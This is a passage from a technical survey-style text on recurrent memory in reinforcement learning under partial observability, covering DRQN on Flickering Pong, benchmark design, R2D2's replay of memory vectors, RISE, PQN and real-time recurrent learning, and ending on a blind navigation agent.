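wₜ = (1 − δ) P wₜ₋₁ + δ log O(oₜ | ·)

The matrix P does the rearranging, and the last term has one entry for each state. The filter's memory covers roughly the last 1/δ steps. That span must be long enough to average out misleading observations and short enough that an unexpected change within it is rare. As ε goes to zero, both δ and ε/δ must also go to zero.

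Under those conditions, the probability that the filter's best guess about the state is wrong also goes to zero. With δ proportional to 1/log(1/ε), the long-run error shrinks at least as fast as ε log(1/ε), up to a constant, which is the same order as for the exact belief. Zhao and colleagues set δ = 0.7/log(1/ε) in an example with two states and a sensor that is right 90% of the time. For ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.15 and the memory lasts six or seven steps. The more predictable the environment, the closer 1 − δ should be to 1, just as a forget gate should stay near 1 while a fact remains true.

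The proof also requires that every observation have some chance of occurring in each of the states that keep recurring, and that those states be distinguishable, either from single observations or from the usual sequence of observations. If the agent's actions affect the state, the matrix P must change with the action, but Λ is fixed in the linear unit of Wang and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't cover environments with a lot of randomness. Zhao and colleagues point out that memory may help less in such environments, because if the next state is random regardless of the present one, the past contains no information about it. This leaves open the intermediate cases, where the past is informative but the transitions are far from predictable.

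The theorem also shows only that a good linear memory exists, not that training will find it. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a small game in which an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and sees only the number of the beacon with the strongest signal. The agent has a 5% chance of overshooting and a 5% chance of slipping. A filter built from the game's rules, with 12 numbers in its memory vector, quickly led to a good policy, and the exact belief gave the best returns. A general-purpose linear memory that learned from scratch did worse than both, even with 256 numbers.

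## Playing Atari when the screen flickers

Each observation in the T-maze is three digits, so the agent has little to learn about what it sees. An agent that plays Atari has to learn to recognise a ball or an iceberg from pixels while also learning what to remember. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone trained an LSTM to do both and compared it with the usual remedy for games like Pong, which is to give the agent a stack of recent frames.

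### A deep Q-network with an LSTM inside

They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), a network for Q-learning that Mnih and colleagues had tested on 49 Atari games. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted return, Q(s, a). Training reduces the square of the Q-learning error

(r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where Q̂, which makes the prediction for the next state s′, is an older copy of the same network. Without the copy, every update would also shift the target the network is learning to match, and the estimates could oscillate or diverge. The program therefore refreshes the copy only once every 10,000 updates. It also draws its training examples at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

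In place of the state s, DQN received a four-frame stack. Hausknecht and Stone could not find any of the 49 games in which four frames still left the player short of information. (Blackjack would have been an exception, because the dealer's cards are face down, but the emulator did not support it.)

Hausknecht and Stone's deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) receives one 84-by-84-pixel frame at a time. Three convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns anywhere in the image, process it first. In DQN, an ordinary layer comes next. Hausknecht and Stone replaced that layer with an LSTM of the same size and kept the other layers, including the output layer that gives one Q-value per action. In trials on the game Beam Rider, this worked much better than inserting the LSTM after the ordinary layer, perhaps because this arrangement gives the LSTM the visual features directly. Giving the LSTM network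 four frames at every step did not improve its scores, possibly because the larger network overfitted its experience.

### Flickering Pong

Four frames already contain what the player needs, so Hausknecht and Stone hid some of that information in Flickering Pong, where the whole screen goes blank with probability 0.5 at every step. The agent needs at least two visible frames to work out the ball's velocity. A stack of four contains fewer than two in 5 cases out of 16, or about 31% of the time, compared with about 1% for a stack of ten.

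A blank screen is equally likely in every state, so it gives no evidence about where the ball is. The factor O(o | s′) in the belief update is therefore the same for all states and cancels out, leaving only the prediction of how the ball has moved. A good memory for this game should likewise keep updating its estimate of the ball's position while the screen is blank.

To make the comparison fair, Hausknecht and Stone set up both networks so that they could learn from the same ten screens. DRQN received one frame per step, and its training passed the error back through ten steps. The DQN received the last ten frames at once, so its convolutional layers can detect motion by comparing the ball's positions in different frames. A single frame shows no motion, so DRQN's LSTM has to work out the velocity as well as make up for the blank screens.

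To see what the networks had learned, Hausknecht and Stone looked for the screens that activated individual units most strongly. In the ten-frame network, some convolutional units responded to a ball moving in a particular direction. Individual LSTM units in DRQN responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it.

DRQN scored 12.1 on Flickering Pong, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and DQN scored −9.9, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 points wins, so DRQN usually won comfortably and DQN usually lost. The results table lists DQN without its number of frames, so the −9.9 may be the score of the standard four-frame version, which would make the 22-point gap less informative.

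The recurrent network took longer to train but less time to choose an action. On the same graphics card, a backward pass took 77 milliseconds for the recurrent network, with one frame per step unrolled over ten steps, and 27 milliseconds for the network that took a stack of ten frames. A forward pass, which is all the agent needs while playing, took 2.5 milliseconds for the recurrent network and 9 milliseconds for the stacked-frame network.

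### Nine other games, with and without flicker

Pong turned out to be an exception. Hausknecht and Stone trained both networks on nine other games, first in their ordinary form and then with the same flicker. The mean scores were:

| Game | Ordinary, DRQN | Ordinary, DQN | Flickering, DRQN | Flickering, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1020 | 1070 | 1032 | 1010 |
| Beam Rider | 3269 | 6923 | 618 | 1686 |
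| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3534 | 3653 | 4319 | 5268 |
| Chopper Command | 2070 | 1460 | 1330 | 1450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2048 | 2363 | 1739 | 1824 |

In the ordinary games, the difference between DRQN and DQN was statistically significant in only two. DRQN did better on Frostbite, scoring 2875 against DQN's 519, and worse on Beam Rider, scoring 3269 against 6923. In Frostbite, the player jumps across rows of drifting ice to build an igloo, then enters it to reach the next level. After about 12,000 episodes, DRQN learned to finish the first level reliably, and its score rose sharply. In the flickering version, DRQN no longer had this lead. DQN remained significantly better at Beam Rider with flicker, and none of the other eight differences in the flickering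 games was significant.

These comparisons are less certain than their significance tests suggest. Hausknecht and Stone evaluated their agents by averaging ten episodes at a time, but they don't report how many networks of each kind they trained per game. If they trained only one, the tests cannot distinguish a better design from a lucky training run.

They also tested how agents trained without flicker cope with it. They took the highest-scoring agents from the nine ordinary games and blanked some of their frames at various rates, without further training. Both kinds of agent scored much lower, but DRQN kept a larger share of its original score at every rate. A plausible reason is that DQN had been trained only on four complete frames at a time, whereas DRQN's memory vector still holds useful information when a frame is missing. This result averages percentages over the nine games, and it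 is unclear how the calculation treats Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, where the original scores were negative. Conversely, a DRQN trained on Flickering Pong improved as more of its frames became visible, and played almost perfectly when it saw them all.

Hausknecht and Stone concluded that, for the same length of history, recurrence is a viable alternative to stacking frames. It gives "no systematic advantage when learning to play the game", but the recurrent network adapts better if the quality of the observations changes after training. They did not determine why Pong and Frostbite are well suited to recurrence.

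### Windows that are too short, and windows that go unused

Flickering Pong rarely challenges a ten-frame stack much, since the chance of ten blank screens in a row is only 1 in 1,024. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) used longer gaps. In its simulation, a robot arm defends a goal in air hockey and chooses a movement 50 times per second. The arm sees the puck for 100 milliseconds while its mallet stays still, then loses sight of the puck for up to 400 milliseconds.

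The shots include 90 pairs designed to require memory. The two pucks in a pair are at almost the same point when tracking stops, and the agent's observations at that moment are identical, but the pucks then head for opposite sides of the goal. A deterministic agent without memory responds to both in the same way, although they require different movements.

Fan and Obst used reward to train a large agent with a learned memory, then trained smaller networks to copy its actions. When the puck was out of sight for 400 milliseconds, the memoryless copy saved 44.4% of shots. A copy that received the last ten puck observations, or about 200 milliseconds, saved 86.0%, and the recurrent copies saved between 97.8% and 98.8%. The ten-observation copy performed well in shorter gaps, but did worse than the recurrent copies when the gap was longer than the period its observations covered. A purely linear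 memory did as well as a GRU, which fits the theory of Zhao and colleagues, since a puck that slides out of sight moves predictably.

They also erased the large agent's memory at the moment it lost the puck. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, so the agent depended on what it had stored.

The ten-step stack contains no sighting of the puck for the second half of a 400-millisecond gap, so 86.0% is surprisingly high. Fan and Obst did not establish the reason, but they suggest that the arm's position may be one clue. An arm that has already moved left shows that the puck was heading there. Their comparison is also better evidence of what small networks can hold in memory than of what they would learn on their own, because the copies never had to discover from reward what to remember.

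Agents can also fail to learn to use a window that is long enough. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) gave agents the last 32 readings of a visible quantity, which was enough to estimate a second, hidden quantity. These agents did no better than memoryless ones trained with the same settings. The paper also reports that the benefit of frame stacking varied between implementations, so this result doesn't mean that stacks are generally useless.

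In the T-maze, a frame stack has to be longer than the corridor, because it always drops the oldest observation. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) proposes that the agent learn which observation to drop. A short stack could then keep the observation of the sign and drop those of the corridor.

### How much depends on the settings

For some years, recurrent networks had a poor reputation in problems with hidden state. Many papers reported that a more specialised method beat a plain recurrent baseline. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that these baselines were badly tuned. They compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent with specialised methods on 21 environments previously used to test those methods. The recurrent agent did at least as well on 18 of them.

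Ni and colleagues' agents, like many in robot control, have two networks: an actor that chooses the action and a critic that predicts the return. When the two shared one recurrent network, training failed on both simple tasks where they tested this, probably because the critic's errors outweighed the actor's. Giving each its own recurrent network solved the problem. Changing the learning algorithm made a bigger difference than most memory designs do. In one simulated walking task with velocities hidden, switching from TD3 to SAC, both standard algorithms, raised the return from 311 to 2,124. The choice between an LSTM and a GRU usually mattered little.

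The best training sequence length varied by task. In a walking task that showed the agent only velocities, training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised the return from 121 to 264. This seems odd, because the agent has to add up velocities over time to work out its position, so longer sequences should help. In another task, where a simulated runner has to discover its target speed, lengthening the sequences from 64 to 400 steps improved the return by 14%. Earlier papers had used anything from 1 to 2,048 steps.

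These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison between recurrence and frame stacking. Hausknecht and Stone held most settings fixed to isolate the change in the network, but those settings may have suited one version better than the other.

### Does the task need memory at all?

The choice of task can distort a comparison just as much. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) built *POPGym*, the collection of memory tasks on which Wang and colleagues later tested frozen networks. It contains 15 environments, including card games, mazes and pole balancing, each with at least three levels of difficulty. Morad's team trained 13 kinds of network on it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts the policy in small steps).

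Each run's score was its best average reward at any point in training, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score over all tasks was 0.349 for the GRU, 0.255 for the LSTM, 0.249 for a plain recurrent network, 0.190 for frame stacking and 0.067 for a memoryless network. The plain recurrent network came much closer to the LSTM than it had in Bakker's T-maze, and fading or exploding errors did not hamper its training. But with three runs per setting and one learning algorithm, the small gap between the LSTM and the plain network is weak evidence of a real difference.

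In the mazes, the memoryless network beat nearly all the others. An agent can explore many mazes by following a wall, which requires no memory. An agent that saw velocities and the current step number, but no positions, almost solved an easy version of pole balancing. Morad and colleagues had not expected this, because the step number doesn't reveal the missing positions. A network can therefore do well on such tasks without remembering anything.

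In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a test that a task should pass before being used to compare memories. They call an environment memory-improvable if an agent that receives more information about the state does better than one that receives less, with everything else roughly equal. A good memory could close the gap between the two agents.

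They illustrate this with the game Battleship, in which the player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In an easier version, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is everything a perfect memory could supply. In a third version, it also sees the ships. Even a perfect memory couldn't supply the positions of ships the agent hasn't hit, because they aren't in its history. Tao and colleagues used the average result of an optimal belief policy as the ceiling for Battleship.

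Several popular tasks fail this test. In simulated walking, recurrent agents with positions or velocities hidden from them often beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. The memoryless agents weren't missing any information, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, for example by making learning easier. Ni and colleagues had noticed the same thing and attributed it to settings they had tuned for the recurrent agents. Tao and colleagues also found that the width of the network and the number of parallel environments could change the results considerably.

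The Atari experiment lacks this kind of check. Hausknecht and Stone did not report scores for a DQN that received a single frame and had no memory, so their results don't show how much memory helps in each game. If one frame were nearly enough for Bowling, for example, we could learn nothing about the memories of DRQN and DQN from a tie on that game.

Tao and colleagues put together a suite of tasks that pass the test, including Battleship, two mazes and a survival game that hides the player's inventory. They ran each agent 30 times. Two recurrent methods and a transformer all scored higher than the agents with less information, so all three kinds of memory helped, but they scored lower than the agents with more information.

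Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, used seven tasks from the suite to test a recurrent network that rotates its memory vector at each step without shrinking it. They changed only the recurrent part of the agent, so differences in the other layers cannot explain the results. On some tasks, their networks received up to two or three times the reward of the baselines, which suggests that the GRU had left much of the gap open.

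The absence of a gap can be misleading too. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents in a maze like the active T-maze, with an object near the start in place of the sign. The agent has to go and look at the object to know which way to turn. Agents with a GRU or an LSTM chose the correct turn about half the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers added a small reward for seeing something new, success rates rose by 42 and 48 percentage points, because the agents could already remember the object and now learned to look at it.

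The extra reward doesn't replace memory. In a second task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and goes back to the start whenever it steps off. One version of the extra reward cut a memoryless agent's success rate on this task from 6% to almost zero, because the agent could not remember what it had discovered.

### A simulated chemotherapy patient

If memory makes up for missing information, it should help little when an agent sees everything. *μVLA* (2026) reports this pattern for a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Adding a small recurrent memory substantially improved the model's results on tasks with hidden information and maintained them on tasks where nothing was hidden. The memory was still unreliable over long delays.

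Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, made the comparison within one task. Their agent chooses drug doses for a simulated patient, whose state consists of the numbers of normal, tumour and immune cells and the concentration of the drug in the blood. At each step, the reward is

rₜ = Nₜ/N₀ − Tₜ/T₀ − uₜ

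where N is the number of normal cells, T the number of tumour cells and u the dose. The agent thus earns more by protecting healthy tissue, shrinking the tumour and using less of the drug. If the normal cells fall below 70% of their initial number, the episode ends with a penalty.

The agent sees all four quantities under full observation. When observation is partial, it doesn't see the normal cells, its readings of the other three are noisy, and random disturbances affect the patient's course. The recurrent TD3 agent followed the design of Ni and colleagues, with separate LSTMs for the actor and the critic, and learned from sequences of 32 steps. The table shows the mean final return over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

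| Controller | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent TD3 | 388.8 ± 4.6 | 380.4 ± 12.2 |
| Recurrent PPO | not tested | 308.4 ± 37.0 |
| Memoryless TD3 | 367.7 ± 7.2 | −49.8 ± 252.2 |
| Memoryless SAC | 348.0 ± 4.4 | −154.1 ± 219.7 |

Recurrent TD3 outscored memoryless TD3 by 21 points with full observation and by 430 with partial observation. The spread of the memoryless agents' results shows that their training had become unstable, and improvements often disappeared later in a run. Even so, the standard error of the memoryless TD3 average is only about 80 points, so the 430-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The recurrent agent gave more of the drug early and then reduced the dose in much the same way from one episode to the next. Some of the memoryless agent's episodes ended early because it had killed too many normal cells.

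The gap can't be attributed entirely to the hidden cell count, because the partial condition also added two kinds of noise. A memory can average out noisy readings even when nothing is hidden. Kiram and colleagues also did not test a frame stack, so a short window of recent readings might have done as well as the LSTM.

The reward may also have revealed the hidden number of normal cells. The recurrent TD3 agent receives its past rewards and doses as inputs along with its observations. Rearranging the reward formula gives Nₜ/N₀ = rₜ + Tₜ/T₀ + uₜ, and the agent has all three terms on the right, apart from the noise in the tumour reading. It could therefore recover the number of normal cells one step earlier without using the longer treatment history. The paper mentions no such input for recurrent PPO, which also did far better than the memoryless agents, so the reward probably doesn't explain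 the whole gap between recurrent and memoryless agents. Testing a memoryless controller that also received the last reward, dose and tumour reading would show how much of the gap remains.

All of this took place in a simulator that gave every patient the same biological parameters. Real patients differ in how they absorb and respond to a drug, so the controller would have more hidden state to infer.

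## Training a recurrent agent from stored experience

Hausknecht and Stone's Atari agent learned from a replay buffer, which is awkward for a network with a memory. A buffer lets the agent learn from each experience many times, and sampling it at random avoids long runs of nearly identical frames. DQN can learn from any single stored step because each step includes its four-frame stack. A recurrent network has to learn from a sequence, and a sequence drawn from the buffer usually begins in the middle of an episode. The network therefore needs a starting memory vector that summarises everything earlier in the episode.

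*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of supplying that vector. Its agent, R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), uses the combination that worked best.

### Ways to start a stored sequence

The simplest choice for the initial hidden state is a vector of zeros. Hausknecht and Stone used it for their ten-step sequences, in a method they call random updates. In the T-maze, such a sequence from the end of a long corridor contains the reward but not the sign, so the network can only learn the average of the two possible rewards. Starting from zeros also trains the network with a blank memory halfway through an episode, which never happens in play.

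Replaying the whole episode from its first step avoids this problem. Hausknecht and Stone also tried this method, which they called sequential updates, carrying the memory vector forward from the beginning of the episode to the end. But an episode can be thousands of steps long, and its neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the updates are less varied than with random sampling. The two schemes performed similarly on their games, and they kept random sampling because it was simpler. This result is weak evidence about tasks that need a long memory, since four frames were enough for the ordinary versions of those games.

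A third option is to save the memory vector. The agent already computes one at every step while it plays, so storing it with the observation and loading it later takes almost no extra computation. The saved vector can carry information from the very start of the episode.

The fourth method is burn-in. The program draws a longer sequence, runs the current network over the first part without learning from it, and uses the resulting memory vector as the starting point for the rest. The first part must itself start from either zeros or a saved vector.

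### Why a saved memory vector goes stale

A memory vector is meaningful only with the network weights that produced it. After thousands of weight updates, the same history would produce a different vector, and the output layers would have adapted to the new encoding.

A memory of a single number shows the problem. Suppose it follows

mₜ = λ mₜ₋₁ + xₜ

where x is 1 at the sign in the T-maze and 0 in the corridor. The agent plays with λ = 0.9, and ten steps after the sign the program saves m = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Training later raises λ to 0.99. The current network would have m ≈ 0.90 at that point in the corridor. To its output layers, the saved 0.35 looks like a sign from about 105 steps ago.

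Burn-in doesn't help here. After 40 more steps of corridor, the saved value has shrunk to 0.23, while the correct value is 0.61. The ratio between them hasn't changed, because the corridor contains no new information about the sign. Starting the lead-in from zero would leave no memory of the sign. In Pong, 40 steps show the ball many times, so the network can work out its position and velocity again whatever state it started from. Burn-in restores only what the agent can observe again during the lead-in, so anything older has to come from the saved vector.

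R2D2 has a second source of staleness. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to one shared buffer, while a separate program updates the weights. The copies therefore act with slightly outdated weights, so their experience is already stale when it enters the buffer.

To measure the damage, Kapturowski and colleagues looked at action values instead of the memory vectors themselves, since a change in the vector matters only if it changes the agent's predictions. They computed

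ΔQ = ‖q(m̂) − q(m)‖ / |max q(m̂)|

where m̂ is the memory vector that training reaches at some step of the sequence, m is the one the agent stored at the same step, and q gives the action values that the current output layers compute from each. Dividing by the largest action value in the sequence makes tasks with large and small rewards comparable. They took the measure at the first and the last step that the network learns from.

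Starting from zeros gave the larger discrepancies. Burn-in reduced them mainly near the beginning of the learned part, and saved vectors reduced them more than burn-in alone. Combining the two gave the smallest discrepancy at the end of the sequence and the most reliable improvement in scores, so R2D2 uses both. However, the reference point for ΔQ, m, came from old weights. A small ΔQ therefore shows that training agrees with the stored vectors, but both could still differ from what a full replay with the current weights would give.

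### One training step

R2D2 learns from 64 sequences at a time. Each has a lead-in of 40 steps followed by 80 steps of learning, and a training step goes roughly like this:

1. The program draws the 64 sequences from the buffer, favouring those on which the network's predictions were recently poor, and loads the memory vector saved at the start of each.
2. The network runs over the 40 lead-in steps with its current weights. The program keeps the resulting memory vector and passes no error back through this stretch.
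3. The network runs over the next 80 steps and predicts the return from each action at each one.
4. An older copy of the network, which has processed the same sequence, supplies the targets. Each target combines the rewards of the next few steps with the copy's prediction for what follows.
5. The program passes the errors back through the 80 steps, adjusts the weights, and updates the priorities of the sequences.

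The error propagates back through at most 80 steps, compared with ten in Hausknecht and Stone's agent. With each action repeated for four frames, 80 steps are about five seconds of Atari play. If an observation becomes useful a minute later, the error still cannot propagate back to it, although the saved vector may retain information about it.

Suitable lengths depend on the setup. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) used the same kind of buffer for its own agent and for an R2D2 baseline, but with a much shorter learned part and a much longer burn-in to reduce the drift in the memory vectors. As a result, more of the computation goes into steps the network doesn't learn from.

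### What R2D2 achieved

R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on Atari-57, a standard set of 57 games, and was the first agent to exceed human-level scores on 52 of them. It also matched the best result on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in three-dimensional environments. Kapturowski and colleagues used the same network design and settings throughout.

R2D2 needed an enormous amount of experience. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) trained a smaller variant on about 200 million frames per game and puts the original at roughly 100 times as many, or about 20 billion. That is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Even the smaller variant ran 192 copies of the agent at once. Comparisons between R2D2 and agents trained on less data are therefore weak evidence of the value of its memory.

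A version of R2D2 without the LSTM learned more slowly than the full agent and reached much lower scores on Atari. This is surprising for games in which four frames seem to show the player everything, and Hausknecht and Stone had found no general advantage from recurrence.

One explanation is that memory helps more in some games than it seems to. A player of Ms. Pacman can see the whole maze, but may still benefit from remembering which way a ghost has been moving. Kapturowski and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of its history a trained agent could use. The agent scored lower with less history, both on Ms. Pacman and on a DMLab maze. This shows that the agent used its memory, but doesn't prove that a good player needs one, because an agent trained with a memory may rely on it for information it could also have read off the screen.

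Recurrence may also help during training in ways unrelated to hidden state. Training on a sequence sends errors from many later steps back through the same convolutional layers, which could teach them better visual features. The LSTM also makes the network larger and changes its structure. In Tao and colleagues' robot tasks, recurrent agents likewise beat memoryless ones that saw the full state. Removing the LSTM removes both the memory and these other effects, so the R2D2 comparison can't separate their contributions. Keeping the LSTM but resetting it every few steps, in both training and play, would have come closer to isolating the effect of memory.

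### Cheaper recurrence, and mixed results

Most of the computation in R2D2's training happens in the convolutional layers, which process every frame of every sequence. Each update runs two copies of the network over 64 sequences of 120 steps, for a total of 15,360 passes. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) propose RISE, a way to avoid most of these passes.

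RISE passes only the current frame through trainable convolutional layers. It passes each frame in the history once through a fixed image classifier, ResNet18, and saves the classifier's 512 output values. An LSTM then reads the saved values for the last 160 frames, and its output gates the current frame's visual features, multiplying each by a number between 0 and 1. Because the classifier never changes, the saved values stay valid, and the program can recompute the memory vector from them with the current LSTM weights at every update. RISE trains the memory, which Wang and colleagues had frozen while training the layers around it.

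An update takes 512 convolutional passes in RISE and 15,360 in R2D2. R2D2 also adjusts more action values per update, 5,120 against RISE's 256, so it uses three passes per value where RISE uses two. RISE's practical advantage is that it can learn from 256 unrelated moments, while R2D2's 5,120 values come from 64 stretches of play. Without saved encodings, giving each of those 256 moments its own 160-frame history would take about 82,000 passes.

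Clark and colleagues added RISE to Beyond the Rainbow (BTR), a strong agent that has no memory and runs on a desktop computer. BTR's average over the middle half of its Atari scores, measured relative to human players, rose by 35.6%. Its score rose from 13,768 to 40,341 on Frostbite, where Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent agent had also done very well, and from 75,190 to 110,521 on Beam Rider, where that agent had clearly lost. But it fell from 428,263 to 256,634 on Seaquest and from 101,441 to 65,735 on Asteroids.

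The gain also depended on the rest of the agent. On a subset of five games, Rainbow, an older and weaker relative of BTR, did not benefit from RISE or an ordinary LSTM. Clark and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may play too poorly for memory to matter. Training on sequences had worked well for R2D2, which had more computing power, but when they trained BTR the same way, its scores dropped below those of the version without memory. Larger batches reduced the drop. This fits their view that similar steps from the same sequence produce poor updates.

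RISE's image classifier is a confound because it brings in knowledge from outside the game. To check its effect, Clark and colleagues replaced its output with a shrunken copy of each frame. The agent still beat BTR, but by less, so the classifier explains at most part of the improvement. They also tried saving the output of the agent's own convolutional layers, which goes stale as those layers learn, and performance dropped only slightly. Stale inputs to a memory may therefore be less harmful than expected, at least on Atari, where the images are simple.

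A history of 20 frames improved performance, and longer histories helped more, up to somewhere between 80 and 160 frames. The LSTM did slightly better than a transformer and ran faster, although Clark and colleagues had not tuned the alternatives as carefully. These comparisons all rest on three training runs per setting.

### Learning only from fresh experience

An agent that soon discards its experience has less trouble with stale memory vectors. PPO, the method used on POPGym, is on-policy, so it learns about the policy that is currently acting. It collects a batch of experience, updates its weights on that batch and then discards it. The memory vector at the start of each stretch of experience comes from the weights the agent had when the updates began, so it is exactly right for the first update.

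But PPO usually trains on each batch several times, and the weights change slightly with every pass. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) examined whether this remaining staleness matters. Its results differed from those of earlier studies, and measurements of the gradients and of how much the policy had changed did not explain why. The paper suggests that on-policy data may suffer less from staleness than data from a replay buffer, but leaves the question open.

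Q-learning can also work without a large buffer. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced PQN, which runs many copies of the environment in parallel and learns from a short stretch of play in each. Because the copies are in different situations, a batch is varied even though all its experience is recent. For a recurrent agent, the program collects several steps from each copy and applies backpropagation through time, without having to correct old memory vectors.

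PQN also does without the older copy of the network that supplies the targets in DQN and R2D2. It works backwards through each stretch of play and computes

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [λ Rₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)]

where λ now sets how much weight the target gives to the rewards that followed and how much to the network's own prediction. In place of the second network, layer normalisation keeps the training stable. It rescales the outputs of a layer so that their mean is 0 and their spread stays fixed, which stops the predictions from growing without limit. Gallici and colleagues prove that this, with a small penalty on large weights, makes Q-learning converge if the layers are wide enough. The proof covers a network that receives the state and has no recurrent layer, so the evidence for recurrent PQN comes from experiments.

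Gallici and colleagues tested recurrent PQN on Craftax, a survival game whose observations consist of about 8,000 numbers. Over a billion steps, it reached a score of 16%, compared with 15.3% for recurrent PPO, in about the same training time. Q-learning with a memory can therefore perform about as well as PPO without a buffer. When they gave PQN a buffer of a million experiences, which took up around 30 gigabytes, the final performance was the same and training took about six times as long.

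PQN relies on a simulator that can run many copies of the environment quickly. A robot that learns from its own movements produces experience slowly, so storing and reusing that experience is more useful.

### Carrying the gradient forward

Recurrent PPO and PQN still unroll the network over a stretch of past steps, and the error goes no further back than the start of that stretch. Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser introduced in 1989, does without unrolling. As the agent acts, the program keeps a running record of how each weight has affected the present memory vector. If g is the rule that computes the new memory vector and ψ stands for its weights, the record follows

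dmₜ/dψ = ∂g/∂ψ + (∂g/∂mₜ₋₁) · dmₜ₋₁/dψ

The first term is the direct effect of the weights at this step, and the second carries forward their effect through all earlier steps. The program multiplies each error by this record and can update the weights at once, without needing stored observations or truncating the influence of early steps.

The record is very large, though. A plain recurrent network with 100 units has 10,000 recurrent weights, and each can affect every unit, so the record holds a million numbers. Updating them takes about 100 million multiplications at every step, and doubling the number of units multiplies this work by 16.

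The cost drops if each unit feeds back only into itself. For the single-number memory above, the effect of λ is

eₜ = mₜ₋₁ + λ eₜ₋₁

which takes one extra number and a couple of operations per step. Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, built on this idea. Their recurrent trace units work in pairs. At each step, a pair of numbers (a, b) shrinks by a factor r and rotates by an angle θ before the new input is added:

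a′ = r (a cos θ − b sin θ) + input₁

b′ = r (a sin θ + b cos θ) + input₂

This is the linear recurrent unit written with real numbers instead of complex ones. One version adds a nonlinear function inside the update. The rotation matters because units that only shrink their stored values can't represent everything a fully connected linear memory can.

Elelimy and colleagues first tested how well a network could use one signal to predict another that follows some time later, as an animal learns to expect food after a tone. With the same computation per step, the trace units made smaller errors than a GRU trained by truncated backpropagation, even when the GRU was unrolled over more steps than the gap between the signals. They then used PPO to train agents on simulated robots with either positions or velocities hidden. With about 24,000 recurrent weights each, the trace units outperformed both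 the GRU and the linear recurrent unit on all of these tasks. In a reaching task that showed the target only at the beginning, the GRU did about as well as the linear version of the trace units and worse than the nonlinear version.

Real-time recurrent learning avoids truncating backpropagation, but the influence of a distant step can still shrink to almost nothing, because the method computes the same derivative as full backpropagation through time. Its running record of derivatives also becomes stale, since it mixes derivatives computed with the weights of many earlier moments. With PPO, the agent can recompute the record after each pass over a batch. Elelimy and colleagues tried this and found, unexpectedly, that the stale record gave better results. They suggest that the stale record may keep the policy from changing too much at once.

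The method saves a lot of time when the agent updates its weights after every step, because backpropagation would have to unroll the past at each update. PPO updates on large batches, so one unrolling serves many steps, and truncated backpropagation was slightly faster. The method is also difficult to use with several stacked recurrent layers, because the program would have to track how each layer's weights affect the memory of every layer above it.

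## What a blind navigating agent keeps in its memory

An agent's score can show that memory helps, but not what the memory contains. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) examines the memory vector of an agent that can do almost nothing without memory. The agent has to reach a given point in a house it has never been in. It has no sight, hearing or touch, and senses only its own movement.

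### Finding the way by bumping into walls

The agent moves through digital copies of real houses. At each step, it can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It observes the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading, all measured from its starting point and free of noise. It also receives its last action and a signal that indicates when the goal is less than half a metre away. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

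The walls are the hidden state. The agent has no collision sensor, so it can detect a wall only by trying to go forward and finding that its position hasn't changed as it should. Even this takes memory, because the agent has to compare its new position with the previous one.

The agent's memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each layer has its own cell state c and hidden state h, so the memory vector has 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent with PPO in 483 houses for about two billion steps. It received a reward for progress along the shortest walkable route to the goal, a small penalty for each step, and a bonus for stopping in the right place. The program computed that route from the true floor plan, so the rewards contained information about the walls. But the agent never received the reward as an input, and there was no reward during testing.

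In 1,008 test episodes in 18 unseen houses, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its path efficiency was 62.9. This score is the length of the shortest path as a percentage of the length of the agent's path, averaged over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. The average for successful episodes alone was about 66.

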